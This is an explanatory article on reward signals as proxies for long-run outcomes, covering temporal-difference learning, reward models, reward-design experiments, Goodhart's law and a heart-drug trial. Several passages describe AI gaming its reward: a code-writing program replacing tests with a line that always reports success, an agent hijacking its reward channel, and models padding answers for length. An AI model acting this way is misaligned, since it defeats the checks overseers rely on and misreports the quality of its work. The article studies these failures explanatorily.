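# Reward signals as proxies for long-run outcomes, and when they mislead

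## What is a reward signal, and what does it stand for?

A reward signal is a number that a learning agent receives after each step and uses to learn what to do next time. Programs that learn to play games use such numbers, and animals have a rough counterpart in the brain activity that follows a good taste or a painful knock. The signal usually stands in for something that arrives later or that nobody measures, such as a finished task, a person's lasting benefit, or an animal's success in surviving and leaving offspring. This kind of signal is called a proxy reward, and it may not match the outcome it stands for.

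In wild foods such as ripe fruit, sweetness is a fair sign of sugar, and sugar is fuel, so a nervous system that responds to sweetness as good will mostly steer an animal towards food. Saccharin tastes sweet but gives the body no energy. An animal given saccharin water will still enjoy the taste and come back for more, but it will be no better fed. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, lists similar behaviour among the familiar facts about feeding, noting that animals will eat with enthusiasm food that meets no apparent bodily need.

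### Agents, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn good behaviour by trial and error. The agent is whatever learns and decides, whether a program or a mouse. The environment is everything the agent interacts with but cannot change at will, which often includes parts of the agent's own body, as Haas points out in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind. At each step the agent is in some situation, called a state, takes an action, and gets back a new state and a reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. The agent's objective is to find a policy that maximises total reward, which may mean giving up reward now for more later.

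The value of a state is the total future reward the agent can expect from it, given the policy it follows. Haas illustrates the difference between reward and value with coffee. Drinking the coffee is rewarding and grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but grinding has a high value because the coffee depends on it.

Nobody hands the agent these values, so it has to estimate them. One way would be to make a forecast, wait for the final result and then correct the forecast. Temporal-difference learning is quicker, because it corrects each forecast against the next one. Haas borrows an example from weather forecasting: if Monday's forecast gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday and Tuesday's gives 60%, the method lowers Monday's estimate at once, without waiting for Saturday. The rule is:

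V(s) becomes V(s) + a[r + V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the agent has just left, s′ is the state it has entered, r is the reward it received on the way, and V is its current estimate of value. The learning rate, a, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The bracket is the prediction error, the gap between what the agent expected and what it now has reason to expect. (Many versions also multiply V(s′) by a number slightly below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. The example below leaves this out.)

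*Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) applies the rule to a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese. Suppose the cheese gives a reward of 1, a is 0.4, and the trial ends with the cheese, so V(s′) is zero. At first, the mouse doesn't associate the sound with cheese.

| Trial | Value of the sound before | Prediction error | Value of the sound after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
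| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.784 |

Each trial closes 40% of the remaining gap. After ten trials the value is about 0.994, and the cheese is almost no surprise. Value also spreads to earlier cues. If a light starts coming on before the sound when the sound's value is 0.784, the first pairing raises the light's value from 0 to 0.4 × 0.784, or about 0.31. No reward arrives between the light and the sound, so all of this value comes from the sound's learned value.

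Haas recounts that researchers in the mid-1990s found that the rule also closely describes the firing of dopamine neurons, brain cells that play a large part in learning and motivation. Their firing resembles the prediction error in the bracket, not the reward r itself.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, without looking up a value when they act. Critics of value-based models have therefore proposed them as a better account of behaviour. Fox and Loewenstein (2025) reply in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* that these methods are not free of value either. The dispute makes little difference to the problem of misleading rewards, because both kinds of method learn from r and can go wrong if r is wrong.

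### Reward, value and outcome

If we replace the cheese with something that tastes exactly like it but contains no nourishment, the reward is still 1. The value of the sound rises from 0 to 0.4, 0.64 and 0.784, just as before. The prediction error shrinks towards zero even though the mouse is losing weight.

Three quantities are easily confused. The reward signal is the number r that the mouse receives when it tastes the food. The value is a forecast of that number, learned from experience and measured in the same units. The long-run outcome is whether the mouse gets fed or, less directly, whether it survives and breeds, and the formula does not include it. The term "long-run" can mislead, because an agent that plans far ahead is planning for long-run reward, not for the long-run outcome. If the reward tracks the wrong thing, better foresight only helps the agent predict that wrong thing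 more accurately.

A reward signal can mislead only relative to some standard outside the learning problem, such as the designer's aim, a person's benefit or an organism's fitness (its expected reproductive success). Within a textbook problem, an agent can't be wrong about its own reward, because reward defines its goal. The reward hypothesis generalises this idea, holding that all goals and purposes amount to maximising a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the hypothesis among the dogmas that have shaped the field.

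According to *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), some texts treat the reward signal and the reward function as the same thing, while others treat the signal as limited and perhaps distorted information about a true reward function, which specifies the real goals. A reward signal can mislead only if it can differ from the true reward function. De Font-Reaulx bases a theory of mind on this distinction, treating biological reward signals as evidence about what is worth pursuing.

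### Where reward signals come from

Designers write some reward signals themselves. For chess this is easy: the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for anything else. Most aims are harder to put into a formula. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a true reward function, which gives every possible outcome a number for how much the designer wants it. In practice this function is too complex to write out exactly, so the agent optimises an approximation. For instance, a designer who wants working software might give a code-writing program points whenever its code passes a set of automatic tests. *Reward Function Design*, an essay on rewards for future AI systems, notes that the program can also earn the points by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success.

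Other reward signals come from human judgements. Hardly anyone could write a formula for a helpful answer, but people can often tell which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes use of this, and it runs in stages:

1. A system produces pairs of answers, or short clips of behaviour, and people pick the better one of each pair.
2. Engineers train a neural network to predict those picks. The network gives every answer a score, and in the usual version the gap between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher one. A gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%.
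3. The network, now called a reward model, supplies the reward signal for training the system's policy. It can score millions of answers that no person has read.

A reward model trained on people's judgements is a proxy for those judgements, and the judgements are a proxy for what the designers wanted, which might be accuracy or the user's lasting benefit. Errors can enter at either step, so even a model that predicted the judgements perfectly would reproduce every mistake in them.

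Human choices are also awkward evidence about reward, because people look ahead when they choose. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the example of a buyer comparing two cars, who may be thinking about how each will age. The choice then reflects value, the benefit the buyer anticipates, which common methods of reward learning can mistake for reward. An older approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward that would explain a person's behaviour instead of using stated preferences. Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, so the result depends on the method's initial assumptions. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) mentions assumptions about how steeply a person discounts the future as an example.

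Other reward signals evolved, with no designer to award points. Haas describes a puzzle about these signals that the researchers Juechems and Summerfield raised. An animal tastes an apple as a sensation like any other, with no score attached, so something in the animal has to turn the sensation into a reward. Evolved mechanisms are the most likely candidates, at least for basic goods such as food and water. People may also generate rewards by comparing their situation with goals they have set themselves. Haas leaves open how the conversion works.

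Singh and colleagues distinguish objects we ordinarily call rewards, such as an apple, from the reward signal, which arises inside the animal's brain. They call a reward primary if evolution built it in because of its relevance to reproductive success, and secondary if it comes from learned predictions of primary reward. For the mouse, the taste of cheese is primary and the sound is secondary. Saccharin misleads the animal at the primary level, and more learning doesn't correct the error because the learning takes the sweet taste as given.

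### What it means for a reward to mislead

A proxy reward misleads when following it leads to a worse long-run outcome than an available alternative would. Suppose a hungry animal can choose between saccharin water, with a reward of 1, and bland porridge, with a reward of 0.6. After some experience, it predicts both rewards exactly. It chooses the saccharin, gets the reward it expected, and stays hungry with food in reach.

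Because the definition requires an available alternative, whether a reward misleads depends on the situation as much as on the signal. If the porridge were replaced with an empty dish, the saccharin water would be just as rewarding and just as lacking in nourishment, but the reward would not mislead the animal, because no available choice would have fed it. The reward also doesn't mislead when the sweetest dish on offer is the most nourishing, however much the signal exaggerates the difference.

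Random noise is a milder problem. If the cheese gave a reward of 0.5 on half the trials and 1.5 on the other half, the sound's value would fluctuate around 1, and a smaller learning rate with more trials would steady it. Averaging can't help with saccharin, because the average reward is itself wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) makes the same distinction between a noisy reward, which most learning methods tolerate, and the harder problem of an observed reward that is not an unbiased estimate of the true one.

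Tampering is a separate case. In one example from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, an agent hijacks the channel that delivers its reward and gives itself the maximum. The agent has interfered with the mechanism that produces its reward, whereas the animal consuming saccharin has not altered its sense of taste. The paper treats hijacked and badly specified rewards as instances of one problem, which is reasonable because both can leave an agent with a high reward and a bad outcome. But they need different remedies, since even perfect protection of the channel doesn't correct a badly specified reward. The distinction is not sharp, because a chemist who designs a molecule to fit the tongue's sweet receptors has arguably tampered with the animal's reward from outside.

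Goal misgeneralisation is the failure most easily confused with a misleading reward. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right but the agent learns to pursue something else. For example, if an agent earns reward for reaching a coin in a game, and the coin is at the far right of every training level, the agent may learn to value running right. When the coin is moved, the agent runs straight past it. The reward function is not at fault, because it correctly gives the agent nothing for doing this. One can tell the two failures apart by checking how the reward function scores the bad behaviour. A high score means the reward misled the agent, while a low score means the problem is in what the agent learned.

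*Reward Function Design* illustrates goal misgeneralisation with people who avoid a highly addictive drug because of their learned values, even though taking it would produce a large reward in the brain. Some people addicted to opioids also take naltrexone, a medicine that blocks the drug's effect, and so change their own reward to match their values. The essay's point is that a programmer whose agent did the equivalent would have good reason to worry, because the training reward would no longer be a reliable guide to the agent's goals. For the person's health, though, the drug's reward was already misleading, and departing from it protects them.

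## Why reward a proxy instead of the long-run outcome?

Rewarding only the long-run outcome would be the simplest way to avoid a misleading reward, but such rewards come late and seldom, and an agent that receives one can't tell which of its many earlier actions earned it. An animal would feel good only when its offspring survived, and a program would score only when it finished its task.

Suppose a task has 50 steps and one reward at the end, and an agent using the temporal-difference rule always follows the same route. After the first run, only the last step has gained any value, because every earlier prediction error was zero. Value then spreads back one step per run, so the first step gains none until run 50. Faster versions of the rule exist, but none of them can start until the agent has succeeded once by luck. If success takes ten correct choices in a row between two options, an agent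 that guesses will succeed about once in 1,024 attempts. Until then, it can't tell whether a failed attempt was close to succeeding.

Reproduction is even harder to learn from. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time. They also cite the economist Arthur Robson, who argued that if descendants were the only reward, each individual would face a small-sample problem. It would have to use a few births at most to work out which of thousands of meals had been good for it.

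Engineers face the same problem. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues observe that the true measure of a task is often just 1 for success and 0 for failure, which is so hard to learn from that practitioners rarely train on it. Instead, practitioners use a denser reward that gives feedback at many points during the task.

### Choosing a reward by its results

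Once a designer gives up on rewarding the outcome alone, some other reward has to take its place. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the choice into a search problem. Fitness here is a score for the agent's whole life, which the researchers compute from outside. The optimal reward function is the one that produces the fittest agents:

r* = arg max (r ∈ R) 𝔼 (M ∼ P) 𝔼 (h ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩) [F(h)]

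Here A is the agent, with its particular way of learning, and R is the set of reward functions it could use. M is an environment drawn from a distribution P, and h is the full history of what happens when the agent lives in M and learns from r. F(h) is the fitness of that life, 𝔼 stands for an average, and "arg max" picks the r for which the average is highest. In practice the search runs like this:

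1. Take one candidate reward function and draw an environment at random.
2. Let a newborn agent live there for a fixed number of steps, learning from that reward.
3. Score the whole life with F.
4. Repeat in many environments and average the scores.
5. Do the same for every other candidate and keep the best.

The set R includes fitness-based rewards, which are given exactly when fitness increases, so by definition the optimal reward in R can never do worse on average than a fitness-based one. Experiments are needed to find out whether another reward does better and what it looks like.

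### Water and boxes

The first experiment takes place on a 6×6 grid, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps in them. Food is in one corner and water in another, and these corners change from one life to the next. The agent can move, eat or drink. Eating stops hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a 10% chance at each step, so the agent has to keep going back to the water to keep eating.

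The researchers compared 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. Each function assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and this one produced the fittest agents:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry almost all the time, so the top row matters most. A hungry agent's reward is 0.04 lower per step if it is also thirsty, although thirst does not itself reduce fitness. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included a penalty of this kind, but the penalty helped only within a narrow range of sizes and worked best at 0.04. Some other reward functions kept the agents free of thirst far more of the time, but these agents ate too little.

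In the second experiment, two boxes replace the food and water. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens it, the box stays half open for one step, and the food escapes unless the agent eats it at once. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step. Each meal adds 1 to fitness. The researchers tried about 54,000 reward functions.

The best reward function rewarded the agent for opening boxes as well as for eating. When food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps, a hungry agent got 0.1 or 0.2 for having a box half open and a small negative reward in every other state in which it was hungry. It learned to run back and forth between the boxes and eat from both. The agent with the best fitness-based reward mostly stayed beside one box and waited for it to close. This wasted time, because a box took ten steps on average to close and walking to the other one was usually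 quicker.

A second version lasted 20,000 steps and had no food in the first half, so nothing the agent did in those 10,000 steps could raise its fitness. With the best reward, the agent opened boxes anyway, and by the time food appeared it already knew how to reach the boxes and open them. The agent with the fitness-based reward had to learn at that point that opening boxes leads to food. Here too, a proxy could be too strong. With some reward functions, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat.

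Singh and colleagues see a parallel in animal curiosity. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and will cross an electrified grid to do it. Monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window. A learned association between exploring and food does not seem to explain this behavior, because such an association fades unless food keeps following, and the urge to explore does not. Children also explore very soon after birth, before they have had much time to learn that it is useful. Evolution seems to have built in a reward for exploring, much as the search built in a reward for opening boxes.

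These experiments used tiny worlds, and the researchers chose which features a reward could depend on. The search found the penalty for thirst without being given it, but only because the researchers had included thirst among those features. The experiments show that an agent rewarded only for the outcome that counts can do worse on that outcome than one also rewarded for something that doesn't count.

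### Limited agents

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that the best reward for an agent differs from its designer's goal because real agents have short lives, poor foresight and incomplete information, and a well-chosen reward makes up for these limits. An agent with unlimited time in an unchanging world, and a learning method sure to find the best policy, would lose nothing by being rewarded directly for the designer's goal.

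They tested the idea with a simulated bird that hunts for worms in three dead-end corridors on a 3×3 grid. Each time the bird eats a worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other corridors. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird can see the worm, but it plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, and the worm may be up to eight steps away. If the worm is beyond its planning range, a reward for eating gives the bird no reason to go one way or another.

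The researchers therefore added a second reward of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action at once earns 0, and repeating it after ten steps earns 0.9, so the bird has a reason to try corridors it has neglected. They searched for the best mix of the two rewards at every planning depth. At depth 0 the bird moves at random whatever the reward, so no mix helps. At depths 1 to 7 the best mix helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two steps further ahead. From depth 8 onwards, the plain reward for eating was optimal.

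In a second test, the bird had no limit on how far ahead it could plan, but it could see the worm only when they were on the same square.

| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0086 |
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
| Rewarded for eating and for neglected actions | 74.5 |
| Remembers where it has looked since the last worm | 115.3 |

The bird that had the designer's own goal as its reward did far worse than one that wandered about aimlessly. Its planning method assumed that what it could see at the moment was the whole situation, so it went on expecting food where it had once found some and got stuck. In the best mix, the reward for neglected actions had almost seven times the weight of the reward for eating. That mix still fell well short of the bird with a memory, so the reward compensated for the missing ability without replacing it. (Shaping rewards,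 extra payments for progress that in their standard form leave the best policy unchanged, would not have been enough, because the bird needed a different policy.)

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would never need a reward different from its designer's goal. The result at depth 8 is consistent with this, but it comes from one small grid, and they offer no general proof. A follow-up paper, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010), presents a method that uses the agent's own experience to improve the reward during its lifetime.

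### A reward that fits one learner

A reward that works well because it makes up for one agent's limits may work badly for another agent. Booth and colleagues tested this with 5,196 reward functions on a modified version of the hunger-and-thirst grid, varying how steeply the agent discounted later rewards, how fast it learned, and which learning algorithm it used. Some reward functions that were among the best in one setting were among the worst in another. Rankings of all the functions by how well the agents ended up doing were largely uncorrelated across settings.

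This matters because people usually write rewards by trial and error. In a survey of 24 experts, 92% had designed their latest reward function that way. Booth and colleagues then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could on the same kind of grid, choosing the algorithm, its settings and the reward. They found that 68% overfitted the reward, so that it worked with the learner they had chosen but less well with others, and 53% wrote a reward whose optimal policy did not perform the task.

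The second failure arose largely because the experts tended to rate how good each situation was, while the algorithm adds the ratings up. Suppose an expert gives 1 for a step without hunger, 0.9 for a hungry step without thirst, and 0 for a step with both hunger and thirst. These ratings rank the situations correctly, but an agent that stays by the water and keeps drinking will earn 0.9 on about nine steps in ten. An agent that goes to the food will earn slightly more while it eats and then nothing on the thirsty walk back, so its total will be lower than that of the agent that stays by the water and starves.

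A proxy reward can hold up better when the environment changes than when the learner does. Sorg and colleagues tuned a reward for an agent in a grid with a dark room, where the agent couldn't tell its exact position. The reward discouraged the agent from going where its predictions were poor. With the same reward in a second grid, where a giant fan blew it off course, the agent ate 78 worms per 1,000 steps. It ate 81 with a reward tuned to the fan and 34 with a reward for eating alone. The first reward worked in both grids because the agent predicted poorly in parts of each, and the reward steered it away from them.

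### Why evolution would make food pleasant

Samuelson and Swinkels come to a similar conclusion from economics. They ask why people want food and sex for their own sake, when evolution could have given them a single desire for descendants. If people understood perfectly how their actions led to descendants, the single desire would work best. But nobody is born with that understanding, and it would be very hard to evolve. Small mutations can slightly strengthen or weaken an animal's taste for carrots, and selection keeps the changes that help it reproduce. It would be much harder for mutations to produce inborn knowledge of what vitamin A does for the body.

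In their model an agent can accept an option, such as a risky meal, or reject it. If it accepts, it succeeds (survives to breed, say) with probability p, and if it rejects, with probability q. It has only imperfect signs of p and q, from which it forms an estimate, δ, of the difference p − q. The agent attaches a utility of 1 to success and a further utility, y, to the act of accepting, which is roughly the pleasure of eating. It accepts whenever y + δ is above zero. The best y from evolution's point of view satisfies:

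𝔼 [p − q | δ = −y] = 0

When the agent is undecided, the two choices should actually be equally good on average. If the agent's estimates are already right in such cases, y should be zero and eating needs no pleasure of its own.

In one of their examples p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent sees it exactly. The true q is always 1/3, but the agent's estimate of q is just a random number between 0 and 1. The best y is then 1/3. Working out how often the agent goes wrong gives these figures:

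| | No pleasure (y = 0) | Best pleasure (y = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts when it should reject | 5.6% | 16.7% |
| Rejects when it should accept | 22.2% | 5.6% |
| Succeeds | 50.0% | 52.5% |

An agent that knew q would succeed 55.6% of the time. The pleasure closes almost half of the gap between that rate and the agent's success rate without it, but it also triples the number of bad meals the agent accepts. It is worth having only because it stops the agent from rejecting a larger number of good meals.

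The right amount of pleasure to attach to an action depends on close decisions, because a small bonus doesn't change a choice the agent is already sure of. An agent that overrates food on average could still benefit from a push towards eating if it underrates food when it is undecided. A useful action also doesn't always need to be pleasurable itself. For example, an agent that already likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need to enjoy courtship.

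One difficulty is that the same pleasure has to guide the agent in situations where it makes different errors. A hunter may judge the dangers of today's hunt quite well but badly underrate the chance of a famine next year. He would do best to trust his judgement about the hunt but distrust it when there is a steak in front of him. Samuelson and Swinkels show that evolution could achieve this by making it unpleasant to leave the steak uneaten, so that food in sight is harder to refuse than food he would have to go and find. On their account, the discomfort of leaving cashews on the table is useful, not a mistake. However, their mathematics shows only that such a design can raise fitness, which is not evidence that human appetites evolved this way.

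### Letting rewards evolve

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, let rewards evolve in a population instead of using a central search. Their agents move around a walled field looking for food, which supplies the energy they use to live and move. Agents are more likely to die when they are old or low on energy, and more likely to produce a child when they have plenty of energy. The child inherits its parent's reward function with small random changes, but none of what the parent learned. The reward function has two weights, one for food eaten and one for the effort of moving, and both start close to zero.

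After 300 to 400 generations, the food weight was almost always positive in all five runs. The weight for effort was slightly negative in three runs, as one would expect if penalizing effort saves energy, but strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya guess that a reward for moving helps newborn agents, which may not have found any food yet and have nothing else to learn from. The same reward would make agents that already know how to forage waste energy for the rest of their lives.

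A further experiment added poisonous items, which cost an agent roughly half the energy that a normal item supplied. Agents could tell the two apart, and the reward function had a separate weight for poison. In most runs that weight evolved to be positive, so agents were rewarded for eating poison, even with up to 40 poisonous items in the field against 120 normal ones. The populations still survived, with a larger reward for normal food. Selection apparently shaped the reward that mattered most for survival and let the other drift. When food was very plentiful, even the reward for normal food hardly evolved, probably because agents could survive with almost any reward. These few runs of one simulation show that selection for survival can leave agents with a reward for something harmful, but not how often that happens in real animals.

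### What an average lets through

Selection of this kind, whether by a designer or by births and deaths, favors rewards with good overall results, so a selected reward can still do harm in some cases. Suppose a signal raises fitness by 1 in 95 out of 100 equally likely environments and lowers it by 5 in the other 5. Its average effect is (95 × 1 − 5 × 5) / 100, or +0.70. Selection will favor it over a signal that has no effect, and even over one that adds 0.6 everywhere. The loss in each bad environment would have to reach 19 before the average fell to zero.

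A signal that did the same good in the 95 environments and nothing in the other 5 would average +0.95, and selection would favor it. So rare harm lasts only if something prevents the better signal from taking over. Sometimes the reward function can't distinguish the bad cases. In the hunger-and-thirst experiment, rewards could depend on the agent's hunger and thirst but not on its location, so no reward in the set could have made an exception for a dangerous corner. In other cases a better signal is possible, but its advantage is too small to stand out from chance. If the bad environment came up once in 1,000 lives, a loss of 5 would lower the average by only 0.005.

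Gains in good environments can make up for a loss of 5 only if some carriers of the signal survive to collect them. If a signal leads to the death of all its carriers in one bad year, there are no later years to average over. The formula can account for this because F can give such a life or lineage as low a score as the designer likes, but the designer has to anticipate the possibility.

The average also depends on the mix of environments. If the bad ones go from 5 in 100 to 20 in 100, the same signal averages −0.20. Selection may eventually replace the signal, but an agent born with it will keep learning from it all its life.

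## How can a signal that is right on average mislead in one case?

Imagine a forager that judges food by sweetness and has 100 foods around it. In 99 of them, sweetness is spread evenly from 0 to 5, and nutrition equals sweetness. The last food has a sweetness of 10 and no nutrition. Across all 100 foods, the correlation between sweetness and nutrition is about 0.80, so sweetness is a good guide on average. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would be no relation.

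The forager comes across k different foods at random and eats the sweetest. The odd food is among them with probability k/100, and if it is, the forager picks it and gets nothing. Otherwise the forager gets the best of k ordinary foods, which on average has a nutrition of 5k/(k + 1). Its expected nutrition is therefore:

(1 − k/100) × 5k/(k + 1)

| Foods compared (k) | Average sweetness of the choice | Average nutrition of the choice |
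|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 |

Comparing two foods instead of one raises the average value of the best ordinary food from 2.5 to 3.3 and adds only one percentage point to the risk of meeting the odd food. Each further food adds the same risk but a smaller gain. The tenth food brings an expected gain of about 0.041, but the extra risk lowers the expected value by 0.045 (1% of a meal worth 4.5), so from the tenth food on, more searching does harm. A forager that compares 50 foods eats no better than one that takes the first food it finds, although its choice is almost three times as sweet.

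The correlation alone doesn't reveal this danger. Suppose instead that 20 of the 100 foods have no nutrition and a middling sweetness of 2.5, while the other 80 are ordinary. The correlation is about 0.79, almost the same as before, but a forager that compares all 100 foods gets one with a nutrition of 5. It avoids all 20 bad foods, whereas in the first set it picks the only bad one. Among the foods in the first set with a sweetness of at least 4.5, the correlation is about −0.98.

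This is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways a measure can mislead when this happens: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

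### Selecting extremes

The mildest kind, regressional Goodhart, requires only random error. If a score is the true goal plus noise, the highest scores usually combine a high goal value with noise that raised the score. When the goal and the noise are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero with equal variance, the expected goal value is half the score, so a score of 4 predicts a goal value of 2. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidate is probably not the best player, but he is likely to be better than a candidate picked at random.

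Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also fairly harmless, because a higher score still means a higher expected goal, and someone who knows the size of the noise can correct for it. If the score is the only information available, no other choice does better on average than the highest-scoring one. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that this doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The objection is fair, because the law describes a statistical regularity collapsing, and here the regularity still holds.

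The forager's problem is extremal Goodhart, in which selection pushes the score into a range where the observed relation no longer holds. This can happen even when the underlying relation never changes, because people often learn it from a narrow range. Suppose the benefit of a medicine at dose d is d − 0.1d². Between doses of 0 and 1, the benefit almost equals the dose, so a researcher who had tested only small doses might reasonably conclude that more is better. But the benefit peaks at a dose of 5 and falls to zero at 10. Results from small doses would fit both "more is better" and the true formula, so collecting more of them would be a slow way to find the mistake.

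### Treating the sign instead of the cause

A signal can also track an outcome without helping to produce it. A pupil's grade usually reflects how much the pupil has learned, but changing the grade doesn't teach the pupil anything. Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal Goodhart. It can also happen when the signal and the outcome share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example that informative answers tend to be long, so a language model may learn to write longer answers that are no better.

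A much more serious example comes from medicine. People who have survived a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produce many extra beats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that treating the beats looked sensible because a heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, which can cause extra beats that can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. Several drugs suppressed the beats well.

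The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs saved lives. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients, and one of the drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 (75%). Only these patients entered the main trial, which randomly assigned each of them to the drug or a placebo. The treatment had therefore already succeeded by the proxy measure in every patient who entered.

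The organisers stopped the trial of two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. The final results for these drugs, published in 1991 after an average follow-up of ten months, were:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

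In total, 8.3% of patients on the drugs died, against 3.5% on placebo, a difference that Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, called highly significant. The placebo was an available alternative with a better outcome, so this was a misleading case in the full sense. Random assignment makes it hard to attribute the gap to differences between the patients.

The drugs in the trial must have done some harm of their own. If the extra beats had been only a sign of a damaged heart, and the drugs had only suppressed them, the two groups should have died at about the same rate. Mistaking a sign for a cause, a common explanation of the trial, therefore can't be the whole explanation. The investigators did not know how the drugs did harm, though a later review, *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, attributes the deaths to scarring and poor blood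 supply left by the heart attack. The trial doesn't rule out that suppressing the beats had some benefit, which the drugs' other effects outweighed. Either way, the heart recording could not warn the doctors of the harm, because it measured only the extra beats.

### Changed circumstances

In other cases, the signal was right when people or animals learned to rely on it, but conditions later changed. Sweetness was a fairly reliable sign of sugar until chemists produced saccharin. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built to measure. A reading that indicated moderate damage in ordinary weather could indicate much worse damage in a hurricane.

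Sometimes acting on a signal changes the conditions it measured. A company that builds windmills where the wind is strongest may slow the wind by building too many. Manheim and Garrabrant classify this as causal Goodhart and point out that it can happen even when the original measurements were correct.

Other people can also change the relation between a signal and an outcome once they know what someone is measuring, which is the adversarial kind. In a well-known story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. Dead cobras had been a reasonable sign of fewer live ones until people had a reason to breed them.

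A measure can become misleading even if nobody sets out to cheat. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, describes how this can happen in science. Universities have to appoint researchers before anyone can know which findings will hold up, so they rely on publication counts and the standing of journals. He recounts a model by Smaldino and McElreath in which less careful methods produce more papers and successful scientists pass on their methods. Careless methods spread through the field, although no scientist in the model changes method in response to the incentive. Publication counts rise and become a worse guide to good research. The model assumes that cutting corners always produces more papers, so how well it applies to a field depends on whether that is true there.

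### When the relation runs the other way

A signal can also be right for most individuals and wrong for a minority, even without extreme values or a change in the world. Flecainide, one of the drugs in the heart trial, is a possible example. Doctors also use it to treat rhythm disturbances that begin above the heart's main pumping chambers. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs*, a review of its pharmacology, reports a good safety record in such patients whose hearts are otherwise healthy. A comparison of 236 patients treated with flecainide and 154 patients from another clinic found no significant difference in survival over six years. The comparison was not randomised, so it is weaker evidence than the deaths in the heart attack survivors.

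In a hypothetical clinic, 95 of every 100 patients taking flecainide have otherwise sound hearts and 5 have survived a heart attack. A steadier heartbeat on the drug might well be associated with better outcomes across the clinic, but among the heart attack survivors it would be associated with a higher risk of death. Collecting the same records from more clinics would only make the average more precise. Someone would have to look at the survivors separately to find the problem.

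A warning drawn from one group can mislead when applied to another, just as a recommendation can. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors went too far in applying the trial's result to people with quite different heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence.

### When can a proxy never mislead?

These examples raise the question of whether a designer could choose a proxy with no misleading cases at all. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a mathematical answer. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the rewards rank in opposite ways:

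J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁(π) is the expected total reward of policy π under the first reward function, and J₂(π) is the same for the second. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a change of policy that raises one expected total can never lower the other.

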